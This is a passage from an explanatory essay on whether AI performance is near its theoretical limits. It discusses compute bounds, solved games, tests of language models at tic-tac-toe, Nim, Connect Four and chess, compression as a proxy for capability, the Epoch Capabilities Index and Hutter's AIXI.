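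The chip estimate has a firmer basis because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as *Landauer's limit*. One joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures. At roughly ten erasures per operation, a chip could perform 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about 6.5 factors of ten more than today's figure of about 10^13. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle go further. Within the current approach to chip design, Forethought expects an improvement of only about two factors of ten.

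As for production, AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. Forethought supposes that this share could grow 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would increase the energy available to AI chips about 300,000-fold.

The weakest assumption is that an operation in GPT-6 is worth as much as an operation in a brain. Forethought acknowledges that the true ratio could be higher or lower. If GPT-6's operations were 100 times as useful as a brain's, its starting gap would shrink from five factors of ten to three, and if they were 100 times less useful, it would grow to seven. We can't tell from the calculation which is closer to the truth. The additional four to ten factors are also a judgement about how much better than a brain a learner could be, which is close to the question the estimate is supposed to answer.

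Even a correct estimate would measure what goes into AI, not how well it performs. In Hex, a tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points until the programs played perfectly, after which more computation could not improve their play. In the fitted-curve example for English text, the largest model was 0.09 bits per byte above the floor, and each tenfold increase removed 40% of the remaining distance. Twelve more tenfold increases would bring it within 0.0002 bits per byte of the floor, but the total improvement could never exceed 0.09. Computing power can therefore have enormous room to grow even when results on a particular task have very little room to improve.

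### Are the solved tasks unusual?

The main objection to using known optima is that researchers can find them only in unusual tasks. They have solved checkers but not chess, partly because compulsory captures in checkers clear the board quickly. They have solved limit hold'em, which has about 10^14 decision points, but not the no-limit game, which has more than 10^160. The new eight-piece chess tables cover the 1.3% of positions in which two opposing pawns simplify the calculation.

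Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist quoted in Mind Matters (2021), calls games "a very, very unusual thing". In chess and Go, for instance, both players can see the whole board. Poker hides information, but its rules and payoffs are fixed. In open-ended work, nobody can list all the legal moves, and people may not agree on what the best result is, so there may be no optimum to measure a distance from.

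Measuring only tasks small enough to have known optima probably makes AI look closer to its limits than it is. One neural network's gap from the shortest tour grew about sevenfold between 100 and 1,000 cities, and Leela made errors far more often in a difficult five-piece ending than in four-piece endings. Suppose ten tasks of increasing size have gaps of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, and researchers can find the optimum only for the three smallest. They would measure an average gap of 2%, while the average across all ten tasks is 5.5%.

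Announcements add a second filter. Terence Tao, a mathematician quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, complains that with AI results in mathematics, "successes are announced and failures are not." OpenAI's October release is a partial exception. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems and solved or advanced 372 of them, or 9%. It fully solved 63% of those 372, or about 6% of the total. Someone who saw only the 372 manuscripts could easily have imagined a much higher success rate.

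A task can be very large and still have a known optimum. The shortest tour of 81,998 Korean bars is one of an enormous number of possible tours, and the lower bound for matrix multiplication covers matrices of every size. Researchers reached both results by reasoning about whole classes of solutions at once. However, solved tasks are still unusually precise, because they all have an exact goal and much of the work people do doesn't.

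Some inferences still hold despite the objection, because selection makes them stronger. Observers expected awari programs to play almost optimally, but the programs were choosing the wrong move more than one time in eight. Top Go professionals probably underestimated how far they were from perfect play. Both games have fixed rules and a clear result every time. People who judge performance in medicine, management or research get slower and vaguer feedback, so they have even less reason to trust an impression that someone is close to the limit.

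A proved bound also holds, but only for the task exactly as stated. No system, however intelligent, can sort 12 items with 29 comparisons in the worst case. But these eight cases don't support a typical figure for how much room is left in other work. Even within the travelling salesman problem, the measured gaps range from zero to several percent, depending on the method and the map, and nobody has measured a gap for the tasks that matter most to forecasters.

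## Whether nearness to a ceiling in one task says anything about general capability

Forecasters would need far fewer measurements if performance close to the optimum in one task implied the same in others. General capability means doing well at many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Forecasters might infer general capability from near-perfect chess, or they might expect a generally capable system to play small solved games perfectly.

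### Perfect play without general ability

A lookup table can play a game perfectly and be unable to do anything else. Legal play in tic-tac-toe can reach 5,478 positions, and a file with a best move for each would never lose. Chess tablebases and the poker program Cepheus also store their answers, and Cepheus can't play no-limit hold'em.

Garrido Merchán measured how much of perfect play a program has to store. The networks in that study combined general rules with a list of exceptions. Nim needed no exceptions, and tic-tac-toe needed about 18 per thousand positions. For the two chess endgames, however, the only exact networks had an entry for every position. Perfect play in those endgames is therefore weak evidence of any ability beyond storage.

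A program that learns has to generalise, but usually only within its own game. DeepMind used AlphaZero, a fairly general method, for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, call chess engines "silent experts" because they choose excellent moves but can't explain them. To get explanations, they connected a small language model to a Leela network so that the model could read the network's internal calculations. After further training, the combined program, QUEEN, reached a rating of 2,697 on the scale of the chess site Lichess, close to the median grandmaster's 2,730. Leela supplied much of the skill. In an early version, replacing the Leela network with a written description of the board cut the share of tactical puzzles in which the program's first move was sound from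 74% to 10%.

QUEEN's explanations were less accurate than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, scored their use of chess concepts at 2.76 out of 5. It gave its own explanations 3.61, although it is a much weaker player than QUEEN. It may have favoured its own style, but it also scored Gemini 3.1 Pro higher than QUEEN, at 3.30.

### Language models at solved games

In 2025, language models still made elementary mistakes at tic-tac-toe. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) describes a game in which Gemini 2.0 Flash overlooked an immediate win.

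*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) tested nine newer models against a perfect opponent. Each model played 100 games of tic-tac-toe and 100 of Nim, moving first in half of them. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe leads to a draw, so a model that lost must have made an error. The Nim games started with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, a position that the second player can always win, so a perfect player would have won only the 50 games in which it moved second.

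| Model | Tic-tac-toe games lost or forfeited, of 100 | Nim games won, of 50 winnable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 24 | 44 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 20 | 47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16 | 49 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 10 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9 | 50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 50 |

Rada and Lisý also checked individual moves by exhaustive search, leaving out positions where every legal move was equally good. Among the six smaller models, the share of correct moves at tic-tac-toe ranged from 88.0% for GPT-5 nano to 99.5% for Gemini 3 Flash.

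These models found Nim easier than tic-tac-toe, whereas self-taught programs have particular trouble with Nim. This is probably because a language model can learn the exclusive-or rule from its training text and apply it step by step, while a self-taught network has to discover the rule from positions. The comparison is rough because Zhou and Riis's self-taught programs played with five to seven piles.

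Connect Four was much harder. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each won all ten games against an opponent that moved at random, but none of ten against a tree-search program that ran 5,000 simulations per move. On average they made 10.3 moves before the game ended, about half as many as each player makes when both play perfectly. With ten games per model, the true win rate against the tree-search program could be as high as 28%. Rada and Lisý didn't check the individual moves, though the exact solver that Kong and colleagues used could check them.

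Most of the errors don't seem to come from relying on memory of familiar positions. Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe as a game in which players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. In a magic square of these numbers, the winning triples are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals. A harder version added five to every number, raising the target to 30. In this version, GPT-5 nano's share of correct moves fell from 88.0% to 78.5%, but GPT-5 mini's rose from 92.2% to 97.1%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite got 99.1% right, although only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries mentioned tic-tac-toe.

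No oracle covers full games of chess, so Bhaskar and colleagues used Stockfish to judge moves, counting a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected win rate by at least 10%. On 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided a mistake 89.0% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 86.8% and QUEEN 97.1%. If errors were independent, a player with Gemini's rate would make no mistakes over 40 moves in about 1% of games. Gemini was rated 2,201 and Sol 2,071. By the Elo formula, Gemini would score about 5% against the median grandmaster.

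Results also vary within chess. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), GPT-5 solved every back-rank checkmate puzzle but only 68% of those that required a defensive move. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 52% of the back-rank puzzles and 8% of the defensive ones. Later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 weren't in any of these tests and may play better. Still, models that could write professional software lost quickly at Connect Four, a game that a program with no other abilities can play almost perfectly.

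### When the model can write a program

A program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly takes a few dozen lines of code, and any good coding model can write one. If the model is allowed to run that program, it stops making errors at tic-tac-toe. In larger games, how well it plays depends on how good the program is.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had a language model turn a game's written rules and some recorded games into Python code. They tested the code against the recorded games and had the model fix any errors. A search program then used the code to look ahead and choose moves. This method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in nine of ten games, four of which the researchers had invented. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, used the same approach with models of the GPT-5.4 family. The search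 program beat the language model 29 games to one at Connect Four. The model calls for all the experiments in that study cost about $2.

A 29–1 score doesn't show that the program plays perfectly, because its opponent was weak and its search was limited. Lehrach and colleagues expect such a program to get closer to optimal play with more search time, if the code is correct. Neither study had the model write an exact solver, but a model that wrote or downloaded one for Connect Four could reach the ceiling there too.

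The code can also contain errors that ordinary checks miss. Aguilar Martín tested a small board game in which the material count decides the winner if play reaches a move limit. This rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A check that uses N random games misses such a rule with probability (1 − 0.025)^N, which is 60% for 20 games and 8% for 100. Code without the rule passed the check and was right about at least 98% of the positions the search visited. Yet in 4,800 games, a player with the same omission scored 40.4% against an opponent with the correct rules, compared with 49.5% when both had the correct rules. The language model was good at translating stated rules into code, but it didn't infer the missing rule when given further example games.

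A program should count as part of the model's ability when the goal is to learn what an AI system can do in practice, since the system will normally have a computer, but not when the goal is to learn how well the model itself looks ahead. Once the model can use a solver, though, the game mostly tests programming, and a person with the same solver would play just as well.

Writing code also helps less when no exact method is practical. The travelling salesman programs that language models wrote from scratch still performed worse than LKH, and nobody can write an exact solver for full chess. *AutoHarness* (2026) argues that coding all the rules takes needless work for complex games where a fairly simple strategy would do, and instead combines code with the model's own choice of moves. Much of the work people do has no complete set of rules to code.

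Poor results at Connect Four are weak evidence against general capability, because a model that plays badly without tools may still be able to write a program that plays far better.

### Text prediction and test scores

Text prediction is the most plausible example of a single task that reveals general ability, because text covers almost every subject. A model that can do arithmetic, for instance, will better predict the last line of a calculation.

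In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. They also measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress recent web pages, code and mathematical papers, which were unlikely to be in its training data. Models that compressed the text better scored higher, and the relationship was almost a straight line. The correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect line, and a typical model's average score was about three percentage points from the line.

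The match was much weaker when the text didn't suit the test, as with mathematics scores and compression of web pages. The mathematics analysis left out the Qwen models because they had probably seen some of the test questions and scored higher than their compression predicted.

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer programming models and at first found no clear correlation. They then used more programming languages and tasks, and briefly trained every model to answer in the required format. The correlation strengthened to −0.956, but it was between bits per character and the logarithm of the score rather than the score itself. On such a curve, if saving 0.05 bits per character raises a score from 20% to 30%, saving another 0.05 raises it to 45%. Xuyang and colleagues consider the fit too loose to calculate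 a model's ability from its compression.

A model can also look better or worse depending on the language of the test. Yuan and colleagues tested 56 open models on five collections of text and found that many were strongly biased toward particular languages.

Compression also doesn't measure some of what makes current systems useful. Huang and colleagues tested only base models, which have not had the training that turns them into assistants. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that this training adds little on knowledge tests but a lot on mathematics and instruction following. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), some small models predicted text better than others but did worse on reasoning tasks after further training.

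Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show how close a model is to the limit. A model's distance from the limit is its bits per character minus the entropy of the text, and a correlation doesn't change when we subtract the same number from every measurement. The correlation of −0.93 would be the same whether the entropy was 0.2 or 0.5 bits per character.

Extending the line doesn't solve this problem. Suppose models that need 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 bits per character score 40%, 50% and 60%. If the entropy is 0.46, the line predicts that a perfect compressor would score 88%. If the entropy is 0.30, it predicts 120%, which is impossible, so the line would have to bend somewhere. Results from existing models don't show where.

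Perfect prediction of human text differs from perfect performance because it includes predicting human mistakes. If 60% of writers give a wrong answer to some question, the best predictor assigns that answer a probability of 60%. It may well be able to produce the right answer, but it gets a better compression score by predicting the mistake.

### A common factor, and what it hides

Scores on many different tests tend to rise together, and *Prescriptive Scaling* cites evidence that a few underlying factors often account for most of the pattern. The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces them to one. It gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope α, chosen so that the formula

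expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

fits the known results as closely as possible. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Models that took different tests can still share one scale, as long as enough of the tests overlap. In *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points more than GPT-6 Astra.

Like an Elo rating, the index measures only differences, so a score of 174 doesn't show how far a model is from the best possible performance.

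A common factor can also come from a shared cause. Among children aged 4 to 14, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, but a tall eight-year-old doesn't necessarily know more words than a short one. Newer models usually have more computing power, better data and better training than older ones, which improves most of their scores at once. The common factor is therefore more useful for telling a 2024 model from a 2026 model than for predicting which of two current models will do a particular job better.

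In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, even though the two were roughly tied on the index. On research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble recognising the most important findings.

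One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and its staff standard is a human reference, not an optimum. But a 17-point difference between two models with nearly the same index score is large enough to matter to anyone choosing between them.

A model with a near-perfect score can also be unreliable. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on slightly altered versions of each question. For comparison, a model that is right 97% of the time and makes errors independently would get five tries in a row right 86% of the time.

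Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already answered incorrectly, so it probably overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the overall figure might understate the reliability of a model that works only with text.

### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Huang and colleagues took their working definition of intelligence from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who describes it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Shane Legg and Hutter turned this idea into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which is the best-known attempt to define a general optimum. The score of an agent π is

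Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

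On this measure, perfect performance in one task adds very little to an agent's score. If the shortest program for a game and its opponent is 1,000 bits long, perfect play in that environment adds at most 2^−1000. To score well, an agent has to do well in many environments it has never seen, so it must be able to learn.

Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. At each step, it does the following:

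1. It considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, given the actions it took.
2. It gives a program of length L the weight 2^(−L), so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one.
3. It uses these weights to calculate the expected total reward of each possible plan, including how the plan should change as new observations arrive.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, then repeats the process.

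No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and some of them run forever, which is also an obstacle to calculating Kolmogorov complexity. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps. It needs on the order of t · 2^l steps per action, and even l = 100 means running about 10^30 programs.

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, or formally on the choice of a *reference machine*. Suppose chess takes 10 bits to describe on one machine and Go takes 20, while on another machine chess takes 20 and Go takes 10. The first machine gives chess 1,024 times as much weight as Go, and the second does the opposite. On these two games alone, the two machines would rank a perfect chess program and a perfect Go program in opposite orders.

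The choice of machine matters less when compressing a long file, because the lengths of the shortest programs on two machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits, which becomes negligible as the file grows. In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any strategy a computer can carry out, some reference machine puts the strategy's score as close as you like to the maximum. Take an agent that always presses the same button. We can design a reference machine whose shortest program describes a world that gives full reward for pressing that button and nothing ever again after any other action. If that world has 99% of the total weight, the agent gets at least 99% of the maximum score without learning anything.

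Such a machine is contrived, and one based on an ordinary programming language would probably give more sensible rankings. But no theorem identifies the right machine, and reasonable machines can still rank agents differently. Even if researchers agreed on a machine, they couldn't calculate how far a person or an AI system is from AIXI's score.
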